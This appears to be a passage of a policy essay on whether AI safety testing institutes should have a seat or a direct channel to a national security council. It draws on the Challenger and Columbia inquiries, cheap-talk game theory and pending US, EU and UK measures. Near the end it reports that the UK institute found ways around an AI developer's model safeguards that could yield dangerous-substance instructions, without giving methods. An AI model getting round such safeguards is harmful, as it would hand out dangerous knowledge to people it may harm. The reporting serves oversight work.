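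A civilian testing body can publish its results, as the government does when it crash-tests cars, so that buyers, manufacturers and independent engineers can all use them. Publishing results also makes the testers accountable. If an institute's director assured the president that a model's safeguards were strong, but the institute's report stated that they had failed in a third of attempts, anyone could see the contradiction.

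An institute director who both advises ministers and publishes test findings can find that the two duties conflict. Suppose a security council agrees to let a developer release a model over the director's objection, and three days later the institute is due to publish its finding that the safeguards are weak. Ministers will see the report as an attempt to reopen the decision, and they may stop inviting the director. If the director delays the report to keep their trust, hospitals and companies will start using the model without the warning the government received.

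A partial answer is to separate the results from the advice. The institute could commit to a publication date before the council met, and the director could keep his or her recommendations to the council private. Similarly, Congress can require military officers to state their professional opinion, but it cannot force them to disclose what they told the president.

The line between military and civilian expertise is harder to draw in practice than in theory. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) discusses a proposal by another scholar, Golby, to define the two in advance. Brooks gives reasons to doubt that this can be done cleanly. During President Obama's 2009 Afghanistan review, General Stanley McChrystal pressed for a large troop increase. He later explained that the war was the civilians' responsibility and that, as a "technician", he needed the troops to achieve his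 objectives. But whether he could achieve them depended on Afghan and American politics, which military leaders appear to have underplayed.

A failure rate looks purely technical, but it depends on which attacks the testers tried and how long they kept trying. They also choose which number to put in the first paragraph of their report. If the director knows what the president wants to do, it is harder to keep that knowledge from influencing these choices.

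A seat on the council would give a testing body another reason to stay silent, because members share responsibility for what the council decides. A body that only submits written findings has no part in the decision and can publish them later without appearing to betray a confidence. But a body without a seat can still be prevented from publishing, as happened when officials halted the US center's reports.

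### Other bodies with the same claim

The three premises also apply to epidemiologists, nuclear safety inspectors, climate scientists and financial regulators, who have expert knowledge that leaders need for grave decisions. If such knowledge is enough for a seat on the council, each of these groups should have one, and the council would soon be too large for frank discussion.

The NSC is already large. The Belfer Center's list for April 2025 has 16 members, advisers and regular invitees besides the president. Presidents tend to move sensitive subjects to a smaller group. President Kennedy managed the Cuban missile crisis with an ad hoc group, and President Biden's advisers often met as a "Principals Small Group". In 2025, Trump's officials discussed strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, in what was probably a small-group chat on the messaging app Signal. Each seat added to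 the NSC makes smaller groups more attractive to a president. The technical specialists would probably be left out first, since the other members could argue that they would consult the specialists if a technical question came up.

Defenders of a seat can answer that Congress has added members sparingly, and that adding the energy secretary and the pandemic director did not oblige it to admit every other expert. Congress can also apply a stricter test than the three premises. For example, it could ask whether a danger develops faster than a warning can travel through the normal chain of reports, and whether any existing member already represents the body that would detect it. In the United States, an AI testing center would do fairly well on both counts, because a developer can release a model within days of a test and the commerce secretary is not a statutory member of the council.

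Other bodies could also pass that test, particularly during an emergency, so it would slow the council's growth without stopping it. The crowding objection is much weaker against an independent channel, because a written finding doesn't take up a council seat and a government could let several technical bodies send them. The president's reading time would then be the limit, and each body would need to keep its warnings rare enough that someone still read them.

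## Whether a guaranteed place would improve decisions

A leader who grants an AI safety institute a guaranteed place, whether a seat or an independent channel, gives up some time and freedom in return for better decisions. The case for doing so is that leaders lack technical facts they need, that officials between the testers and the leader lose or soften those facts, and that a guaranteed place would deliver them and change the leader's decisions. There is good evidence that organizations lose warnings on the way up, but much less that delivering a warning changes the decision.

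### Whether leaders lack the facts

Heads of government know less about a new AI model than the people who tested it, but a test result helps them decide only if it could change their choice. It doesn't help a president who would allow the release for economic reasons whatever the test found, or one who has already decided to block the model. It helps most when the president is undecided and would, for example, allow a model whose safeguards fail in 5% of attempts but delay one whose safeguards fail in a third.

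Leaders also may not notice that they are missing a fact, because somebody has usually given them an answer. When NASA managers learned in January 2003 that debris had hit the space shuttle Columbia, a specialist in its heat-resistant tiles told them that any damage would only need repair after landing. The managers welcomed this opinion and did not look for others. A developer's own safety team could reassure a president about a model in the same way. An institute's result would then matter most when it contradicted the developer's, and nobody can know beforehand when that will happen.

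### Challenger and the missing safety staff

Columbia was the second shuttle that NASA lost after engineers had raised concerns. The first was Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of a booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because of the cold. Their managers withdrew the advice during a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and the officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' advice.

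The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". It found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and that the team making key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either. Safety offices at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency but had only two people working on the shuttle's safety and reliability, one spending a quarter of their time on it and the other a tenth.

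Some of the warning signs were in NASA's own records. In the first nine shuttle flights, engineers had found only one O-ring problem in the joints between booster segments. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half had one. No office had put the figures together. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall had placed a formal launch constraint on the next six flights. This meant the problem was grave enough to justify not launching, but Marshall did not tell the higher levels of the program.

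Other information arrived in a misleading form. Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's space flight office, learned that engineers had dealt with the erosion of the O-rings by testing the joints at higher pressure. He did not learn that the higher-pressure test had been in use since the problems became frequent, or that it could blow holes in the protective putty and was a likely cause of the erosion. The commission concluded that nobody had intentionally deceived Moore. An institute's finding could become misleading in the same way if each official who summarized it left out one qualification.

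NASA already had a safety panel established by law. Congress had created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, to advise the agency's head on hazards. The panel had studied the shuttle since 1971, but the commission found no sign that it had ever examined the design of the booster joint. Its legal right to advise was of little use because the panel was small, its subject was very broad, and it had no staff working on the joint that failed.

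The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. It would have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programs it checked. NASA created the office in 1986 with that reporting line. The agency also moved the safety staff at Marshall and Kennedy out of the engineering departments, planned to expand its safety workforce by about 24% in 1987, and set up a separate channel for employees and contractors to report dangers if their managers did not respond.

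### Columbia and the silent safety staff

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, killing the seven people aboard.

Photo analysts had noticed the strike the day after launch. Engineers asked three times during the flight for military pictures of the wing, and each time managers failed to get them. A group of engineers assessed the damage without the pictures and presented the results in a 40-minute briefing. The managers in charge of the mission spent three minutes on the subject at their meeting. The engineers had noted at the very bottom of one slide that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests their model relied on. A senior manager could easily have read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to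 the crew.

This time safety staff attended the meetings at every stage, but they were largely silent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes this partly to changes NASA had not made after Challenger. The new safety chief reported directly to the administrator but had no direct authority over safety in the programs. The safety offices at the space centers still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check, a problem that congressional auditors had pointed out in 1990. They also lacked the means to do detailed analyses, so a safety officer who doubted the engineers' conclusion had no independent evidence to challenge it. One official in Houston held four safety jobs at different levels of the agency and was expected to independently assess work that included his own.

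NASA's safety staff were absent from the key meetings before the Challenger accident and raised no concerns. They attended the meetings before the Columbia accident but still said nothing, so having a seat did not solve the problem. For an AI safety institute, attendance may matter less than having a budget that the responsible minister cannot cut and the means to run its own tests.

The board also blamed managers for demanding proof that the shuttle was in danger instead of proof that it was safe, and for then denying engineers the pictures that might have settled the question. An institute with two days to test a model would be in a similar position if ministers insisted on proof of danger before delaying a release.

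The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's recommendations went beyond giving safety staff a better hearing. The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle program's safety staff. In 2002, a task force had proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" to a launch. The board did not think this was a perfect solution but agreed that such an office should be able to stop launch preparations.

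As models for NASA, the board described two Navy programs, for reactors and submarine safety, and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit body that checks Air Force rockets before launch. The Navy's technical staff control the safety requirements, so the people responsible for schedules cannot relax them alone. The director of the reactor program serves for at least eight years. If nobody offers a minority opinion, the managers must look for the weaknesses themselves. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets that the corporation had checked and 14.6% for commercial ones, but the rockets and their customers probably differed in other ways too. All these bodies can also do more than advise, and if their success depends on their control over requirements, it is weak evidence for what a purely advisory institute would achieve.

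NASA appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell as its first Independent Technical Authority on August 1, 2004. According to SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed NASA's response decided that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. The group noted that the technical authority was now in the chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle program's chain of management, and that a new engineering and safety center could carry out independent assessments.

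### How a chain of officials loses a warning

A long reporting chain can lose many warnings even if each official passes on most of them. Suppose a finding must go through three officials, each of whom passes on bad news 80% of the time. If they decide independently, the finding has a 51% chance of reaching the leader (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). If each passes it on 95% of the time, the chance is 86%. At the US testing center, one person currently holds two of the three posts in the chain, so a finding goes through only two officials. At 80% each, its chance of reaching the leader is 64%.

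An independent channel gives a warning a second route. If the channel works 60% of the time and the ordinary chain 51%, at least one delivers the warning about 80% of the time. This assumes the two fail for unrelated reasons. If the director keeps quiet on both routes for fear of dismissal, the second adds nothing. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often officials pass on an AI institute's findings.

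Officials in the chain also stop mistaken warnings. Suppose testers raise 100 alarms, of which 10 are genuine, and each official passes on 80% of the genuine alarms but only 40% of the mistaken ones. After three officials, the leader receives about 5 genuine alarms and 6 mistaken ones. Without filtering, the leader would receive all 100 alarms, 90 of them mistaken, and might stop reading them. An independent channel therefore works well only if the institute checks its alarms strictly before sending them.

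### A warning that reached the top

Before each shuttle flight, about 20 senior NASA officials voted "go" or "no go", as Kestenbaum (2006) explained on NPR. In June 2006, three years after the loss of Columbia, the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they feared that foam could come off parts of the fuel tank known as ice-frost ramps. The agency's administrator heard their objections.

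Both men also refused to concur when they signed the official certificate of readiness, Spaceflight Now reported. They still accepted administrator Michael Griffin's decision to launch, because they thought the foam threatened the vehicle but not the crew directly. Griffin acknowledged the risk, telling reporters, "We are playing the odds," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff*. He was weighing the danger of another accident against schedule pressure, since the shuttle was due to retire in 2010.

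Discovery took off on July 4 and landed safely on July 17. The safe landing does not show who was right, because a flight with a one in fifty chance of disaster will usually succeed. The objection reached the person in charge, who understood it, gave reasons and went ahead. NASA (2007) later listed a redesign of the ice-frost ramps as the most significant of its further changes to the tank, although engineers might have made that change without the two votes.

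O'Connor was also NASA's head of safety in January 2003, when a colleague raised the request for pictures of Columbia's wing with him and he took no action. His office already signed the certificate of readiness then, so he did not need a new right to object in 2006. The deaths of seven astronauts, the new technical authority and a clearer understanding of foam may all have made objecting easier. An AI institute's director could similarly hold a right for years before feeling able to use it.

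### Advice from someone with different aims

Griffin could accept his two colleagues' warning as stated because they had little to gain from exaggerating. A leader who suspects an adviser wants a different outcome has to decide how far to believe the advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard mathematical model of this problem, which economists call "cheap talk" because the adviser faces no penalty for lying and the leader cannot check the advice.

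In the AI version of the model, an institute knows how dangerous a new AI system is and the president does not. The danger is a number between 0 and 1, and the president considers every value equally likely before hearing from the institute. The president then chooses a level of restriction, also between 0 and 1, and wants it to match the danger. The institute is more cautious and wants the restriction to exceed the danger by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the restriction it wanted and the one the president chose. Both sides know all of this, except that only the institute knows the danger.

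The institute cannot simply report the number. If the president believed its reports, the institute would report a danger of 0.40 as 0.40 + *b* to get the restriction it preferred. The president would expect this and discount the report, the institute would inflate it further, and the exact figures would lose their meaning.

Vaguer messages can still be honest. The institute can divide the scale into ranges and tell the president only which range the danger falls in, and the president then chooses the middle of that range. The institute must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages at each boundary, or it would sometimes gain by naming the wrong range. Each range must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges, the lowest has length (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1))/*N*. This length must be above zero, so *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less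 than 1.

With a bias of 0.05, three messages give 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, which is below 1, and four give 1.2, which is not. The institute can therefore send at most three different messages:

| Message | Actual danger | Restriction the president chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

If the danger is 0.40, the institute would like a restriction of 0.45. Reporting "medium" leads the president to set 0.30, while reporting "high" leads to 0.73, which is further from what the institute wants, so it truthfully reports "medium". With these three rough grades, the president's average loss falls from 0.083 without advice to 0.016, a reduction of about 81%.

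The ranges also differ in width. A cautious institute can be fairly precise when it reports that a model is safe, because the president knows it does not want to understate danger. Its message of high danger is less precise, covering more than half the scale. If an institute leaned toward leniency, perhaps because it needed developers' cooperation, its reassurances would be the vague messages instead.

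With a bias of 0.25, even two messages fail, because 2 × 0.25 × 2 × 1 is exactly 1. The president can then learn nothing from the institute, however often they meet, and would have no reason to listen even if the institute had a guaranteed place. A small bias doesn't guarantee influence either. If the president ignores every message, the institute has no reason to make its messages informative, and so the president loses nothing by ignoring them. This can continue indefinitely.

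A president who also hears from the National Security Agency may receive less precise advice from the testing center. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the decision maker in this model a separate, imperfect source of information and found that the expert's messages could become less informative.

A guaranteed seat addresses the problem of access but not the problem of bias. It could even increase the bias if the director began to slant findings to keep the seat. A fixed term, or a ban on taking a job with a developer soon afterward, would address the bias directly. The model leaves out a good deal, however. Real presidents do not know an adviser's bias exactly, and they meet the same adviser many times, so an institute whose warnings prove accurate can earn trust that the model does not account for.

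### Results that a leader can check

An institute can avoid much of this difficulty because others can check many of its findings. If another team can examine the logs and repeat the test, the president does not have to take the director's word that a model broke into a simulated hospital network in nine of ten attempts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of theory that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began separately in 1981. In their models, people can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it.

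Under that assumption, hiding evidence tends to fail. Suppose a minister who wants a release holds the test results for several models, and the president knows that testers examined all of them. The minister will show the best result. The president will then assume that any hidden result is worse, so the minister does better to show the second-best result too, since it would otherwise be mistaken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to each remaining result until only the worst stays hidden, and the president can guess what it is.

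The president can infer this much from silence only when they know that a test took place. Suppose that 30% of models are dangerous and that the minister passes on reassuring results and withholds alarming ones. If the president knows that testers examined a model and hears nothing, they can conclude that it is dangerous. But if testers examine only one model in ten, chosen at random, and the president does not know which, silence usually means that there was no test. A model the president hears nothing about then has about a 32% chance of being dangerous, barely above the initial 30%.

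A leader who learns only that a test has finished can ask for the result or draw a conclusion from its absence. The right to be told this is much smaller than the right to a seat. Since the US center stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, members of Congress have had no routine way to tell whether its silence about a model means that it found nothing, found something alarming or never tested the model.

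Only part of what an institute knows can be checked like this. Another team can verify a failure rate, but not the director's view that the rate is too high. Testers can also mislead with accurate numbers by reporting only the attacks that worked, or only those that didn't. A channel limited to results and methods would therefore give the president firmer information than a seat that let the director argue for a policy. If the institute also recommended a policy, that part of its advice would be cheap talk, which the president can't verify.

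### Rival advocates

Bias in advisers can also be useful. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in *Advocates* (1999) that a decision maker can sometimes learn more from two biased investigators than from one neutral one. They wanted to explain why courts let each side argue its own case instead of having a judge gather all the evidence.

In their model, finding evidence takes effort, and the decision maker can reward investigators only according to the final decision. Suppose a government allows a release if it sees only favorable evidence, blocks it if it sees only unfavorable evidence, and otherwise waits. A single investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides gets the same outcome, a delay, as one who did nothing, so the government cannot easily reward searching in both directions. If it appoints one advocate for release and another for restriction, each has a reason to search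 hard, because evidence for their side moves the decision.

However, advocates may hide evidence that hurts their own side. A rival may find it anyway, but the government can rely on that only if the two are reasonably well matched. In AI they are not, because the developer, which already argues for release, has more money and staff than the institute and full knowledge of the model. An institute that argued for caution could correct the imbalance only if it had good access to the model.

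The theory is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an institute should be a neutral "science arbiter" in Pielke's sense. A government could keep the institute neutral and assign the argument for caution to someone else, such as an official whose job is to criticize each proposed release. Or it could let the institute argue openly for one side, in which case ministers should discount its judgments as they would a developer's. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument supports letting the institute answer the developer before the decision, but gives much less support to a private meeting with the president, where nobody can expose what the institute has left out.

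### Evidence from wars and crises

Studies of war come closest to a broad test of whether better access leads to better decisions. Political scientist Tyler Jost measured how governments around the world organized their security agencies from 1946 to 2015 and compared this with their performance in international crises. He argued that leaders judge better when institutions bring agencies into their decisions and let the agencies compete in evaluating each other's information. The data fit his argument, since performance in crises depended on the design of these institutions. He illustrated the theory with a case study of China's decisions before its 1979 war with Vietnam.

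An independent channel, such as a private letter, would connect an AI institute to the leader, but would not by itself let the institute and other agencies test each other's findings. A seat at a meeting where the institute, the intelligence agencies and the economic ministries all argue comes closer to what Jost (2024), in *An Institutional Theory of Miscalculation*, calls an integrated institution. His evidence therefore gives some support to a seat over a private letter, while the theory of checkable evidence implies the opposite. A leader could get some of the benefits of both by circulating the institute's letter to the other agencies before the meeting.

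In the book's *Introduction*, Jost (2024) argues that leaders often choose worse arrangements because the institutions that provide the best information also give the bureaucracy the power to punish the leader. A leader who fears rivals in the army may prefer to keep the agencies apart and accept worse advice. Leaders may feel some of the same reluctance about an AI institute, which cannot stage a coup but can embarrass a president who has ignored its warning.

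This makes the statistical result harder to interpret. Leaders choose their institutions, and those who keep their agencies apart may also face unstable politics or weak armies, which could harm their performance in a crisis whatever advice they received. Studying only the crises that occurred also leaves out those that good advice prevented. The link is based on 70 years of data from many countries, so it is much better evidence than a handful of famous failures, but it does not prove that changing an institution would change the outcomes of crises.

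In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts compared what American military leaders and civilian advisers recommended when presidents considered using force after the Second World War. Military leaders were not generally more eager than the civilians to start a war, although they tended to want heavier force once the country was fighting. Their advice on whether to intervene had the most influence when they opposed using force, and generals who favored intervention were much less able to persuade a reluctant president.

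If AI institutes worked the same way, they would be better at stopping a risky release than at persuading a president to approve one. But Betts's pattern may stem mainly from political risk rather than information, since a president who goes to war against the generals' advice takes the whole blame if the war goes badly. A testing institute could create a similar political risk only if the public knew about its warning.

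*Informing the Leader*, another study of American crises in the Cold War, offers evidence against the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", which holds that diplomats always favor diplomacy and soldiers always favor force. It proposes that agencies influence leaders mainly through the information they provide. If so, a leader who leaves an agency out loses facts that nobody else is likely to supply. That is a better reason to include a testing institute than the expectation that it would vote for caution.

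None of this research can show how much a guaranteed place would improve AI decisions. Jost scores whole systems of security institutions, so his results do not separate the effect of a legal right to attend from that of a leader's habit of listening. The American military had access to the president throughout the period Betts studied, which leaves no comparison with a military that lacked it. Scholars can roughly score the outcomes of wars and crises, but a government that blocks an AI model never finds out what harm the model would have done. Governments have so far made very few such decisions, mostly in secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testers' findings affected the most prominent one, the American export controls of June 2026.

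## Designs proposed for AI safety institutes

None of the main proposals for AI safety institutes would give testers a vote on a security council. The American bill that has advanced furthest would let the US center's director send findings directly to the National Security Council. It would also require the White House to include the director when it brings agencies together on AI policy. A House committee approved the bill without opposition in June 2026, but the bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

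### A principal adviser on AI risk

The most ambitious American design dates from about mid-2025, when a policy fellow wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The memo proposes enlarging the US center into a body called CAISI+, still inside the Commerce Department. A statute would make its director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the NSC. The director could:

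- submit threat assessments to the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, when intelligence indicates an imminent or critical risk
- call emergency meetings of the NSC's Deputies Committee or Principals Committee
- contact the national security adviser directly
- issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the NSC's existing emergency channels

The power to call meetings is the most unusual of these. It would let the head of a small civilian center summon the secretaries of state and defense, whereas under the current White House memorandum the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff cannot propose an agenda item.

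The right to use the daily brief is limited because it depends on what "intelligence indicates". A center that learned of a danger only by testing a model might have to persuade the intelligence officials who prepare the brief that a test result counts as intelligence. Congress could remove this doubt by adding test results to the condition.

The memo proposes annual reports to Congress and a review by Congress's audit office after three years. It does not give the director a right to publish, protection from dismissal or a guaranteed answer by a deadline.

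The memo estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. The center would need a secure computing cluster because some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and a foreign government might try to steal them. The cluster could be small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. Without the cluster, according to the memo, the center could not safely hold the weights and its testing would be severely limited. The memo asks the White House to study whether the center should be able to demand access to a model.

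A president could reasonably object to letting a mid-ranking official summon the cabinet. A few false alarms would make the meetings a formality, and the executive branch would probably argue that Congress cannot decide when the president's advisers meet. A narrower right would avoid most of these problems. The director could ask for an urgent meeting, and the national security adviser would have to hold it or refuse in writing within a day.

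Neither Congress nor the administration has adopted the adviser title or the power to call meetings. The memo's target was full capacity by early 2027, but the center's annual appropriation is still $10 million. If Congress created the title without adding funding, the center could end up like the White House pandemic office, whose director has a seat by law but had no staff for much of 2025 and 2026.

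### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has four Republican sponsors, led by Representative Jay Obernolte, and one Democratic sponsor. It would put the center into law within NIST, the federal standards agency, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Under the text that went to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the director "shall be included in any interagency process" on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes, and may submit assessments and recommendations "directly" to the NSC and the White House science office. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0, and none of the amendments it lists appears to change these provisions.

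The right to be included could matter more than a seat, because it would cover the early meetings where officials draft the options. Under the bill, the White House would have had to include the center's director in drafting any order like the June 2026 one on AI security. But the clause does not specify whether "included" means attending meetings or only commenting on drafts. It could be read to cover NSC meetings on AI, since the NSC is part of the Executive Office, or to cover only staff work. It also might not cover an informal decision like the one on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

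The right to submit findings is an independent channel, because the director could write to the NSC without going through the commerce secretary. But unlike the military service chiefs, who can address the president, the director would be writing to a body whose staff work under the national security adviser. The adviser could decide that the president did not need to see the letter, and nobody would have to reply.

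The bill also lets the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". If this had been law in June, White House officials would have found it harder to justify their reported order to stop publication. They could still have pressured the director, whom the commerce secretary appoints through the head of NIST and whom the bill does not protect from dismissal. Publications would normally go through NIST's internal review, but the director would decide how far that was practicable.

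Another clause could limit what leaders do with a finding. Information that a developer gives the center may not be made public without the developer's consent, and no government may use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This protection gives companies a reason to cooperate with voluntary tests. But a company whose model failed a test could argue that the government may not use the result to block the model's release. The government would probably answer that the result is its own measurement, not information the company supplied. The text does not resolve this question, so even if an institute gained the right to warn the NSC, the NSC could be unsure whether it may act on the warning.

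Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has argued for a narrower center. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 he supported putting the center into law but wanted it to focus on standards, "what NIST is really good at". An office that mainly writes standards would have little need to write to the NSC. At the same hearing, Obernolte said that the center's evaluations are essential to the regulators of particular industries and that each administration should not have to create a new agency. By October the administration was reportedly planning to have three of the center's leaders report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, which also weakens his case for a narrower center.

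The bill authorizes $20 million a year, allows at most 15 appointments under its special hiring rules, and expires after five years. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule currently caps such authorizations at $20 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

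In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a larger package as a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It contains the same clause on the NSC and also lists advising the president among the director's duties. The director would send the center's annual report to Congress, a task the narrower bill gives to the commerce secretary. The draft would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and give it $100 million a year for three years.

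The draft would also have the center license private auditors to check AI developers. The center could charge fees to the auditors and the largest developers, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. That would make it harder for a hostile administration to deprive the center of funds, but some of the center's income would come from companies whose models it tests.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan had split the draft into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The safety rules are now in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. According to BillTrack50's summary, the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the center reports to the commerce secretary, its ordinary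 reporting line would matter as much as a channel to the White House if the act became law.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both houses from January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. In February, two senators from each party introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also put the center into law, according to MeriTalk. Support from both parties makes it fairly likely that some version will return. It is less clear that the NSC clause will survive, since it has attracted little public debate.

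### Moving the center or its work

The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study moving the center out of NIST, to another Commerce agency or to its own agency within the department. Two sources told Transformer that some members of Congress have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department, to the Department of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The Commerce Department's main task is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning that a profitable product is dangerous. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

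The secretaries of all three departments are also members of the NSC by law, while the commerce secretary is not. Moving the center to any of these departments would leave only one official between its findings and the council, but would give the center no new right. That official could still leave a finding out and would have other priorities. The energy secretary, for example, is also responsible for the nuclear weapons laboratories.

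A move could make the center less open and less independent of security agencies. Developers may be more willing to share a model with a standards agency than with a military department, and staff may leave during a reorganization. Supporters of a move can reply that the center has already lost much of its openness at Commerce. Transformer does not expect the center to leave NIST soon.

The Federation of American Scientists has also published *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which focuses on expertise and would leave the center's standing unchanged. It proposes a federally funded research center, an outside organization that the government pays to do research. This organization could compete with industry for staff and would give the Commerce Department technical advice. The department would still have to take that advice to the president.

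MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which would give the main testing role to the National Security Agency (NSA). Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on November 10, 2026. Developers of powerful models would have to give the NSA access before release, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, and could get 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. The bill is before two House committees.

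This design makes standing in the White House less important, because a finding could delay a release without the president's involvement. It also solves the problem of access, which the voluntary designs do not. But the NSA works largely in secret. Its review would also concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, so an AI agent that wrongly accused people of crimes could pass. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good argument for including the NSA but a weaker one for leaving out the US center, which could test for other failures and publish its findings.

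### The EU's qualified alerts

The EU's scientific panel of outside experts may send the European AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". Developers of models that meet those conditions have extra duties.

Article 90 of the act, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, requires an alert from the panel to name a point of contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and explain why the panel is concerned. The panel must also add any other information it considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself. The panel can issue an alert without testing the model or proving that it is dangerous, which matters because the experts have no power of their own to demand a model.

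The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. Before the Commission uses its powers to assess the model, it must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit. The AI Office must also tell the Board about any measures it takes, such as demanding documents or evaluating the model. National governments therefore find out when the Commission acts, but they have no similar guarantee of hearing about an alert that the Office closes.

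The panel is not publicly known to have issued an alert, although it has had little time to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025, a year before it gained its full powers over developers. But according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it appointed the 60 experts only on June 1, 2026, so there was nobody to send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

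The procedure requires 31 people to agree on an alert, and the Office may still do nothing, which critics can object to. However, the majority rule filters out weak alarms, and the Office can investigate without an alert. The panel is most useful if the Office has missed a danger or prefers not to look into it.

### A statutory basis for UK AISI

A British law could establish UK AISI, give it powers over companies or give it a right to be heard by ministers. Public debate has mostly been about the first two. Before the institute changed its name in early 2025, the government promised to put it on a statutory footing and to consult on rules for the few organizations developing the most powerful models (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*). Nearly two years later, no such law exists.

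By July 2025 the emphasis had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025) answered a parliamentary question about statutory powers for the institute by saying that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWEEK, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government declined to support a bill to ban superintelligent AI but was still "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

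The strongest call for new powers followed UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. In an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The member complained that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release, and asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. The exchange does not establish that Anthropic ignored the findings, since a developer can repair some weaknesses before release and accept others.

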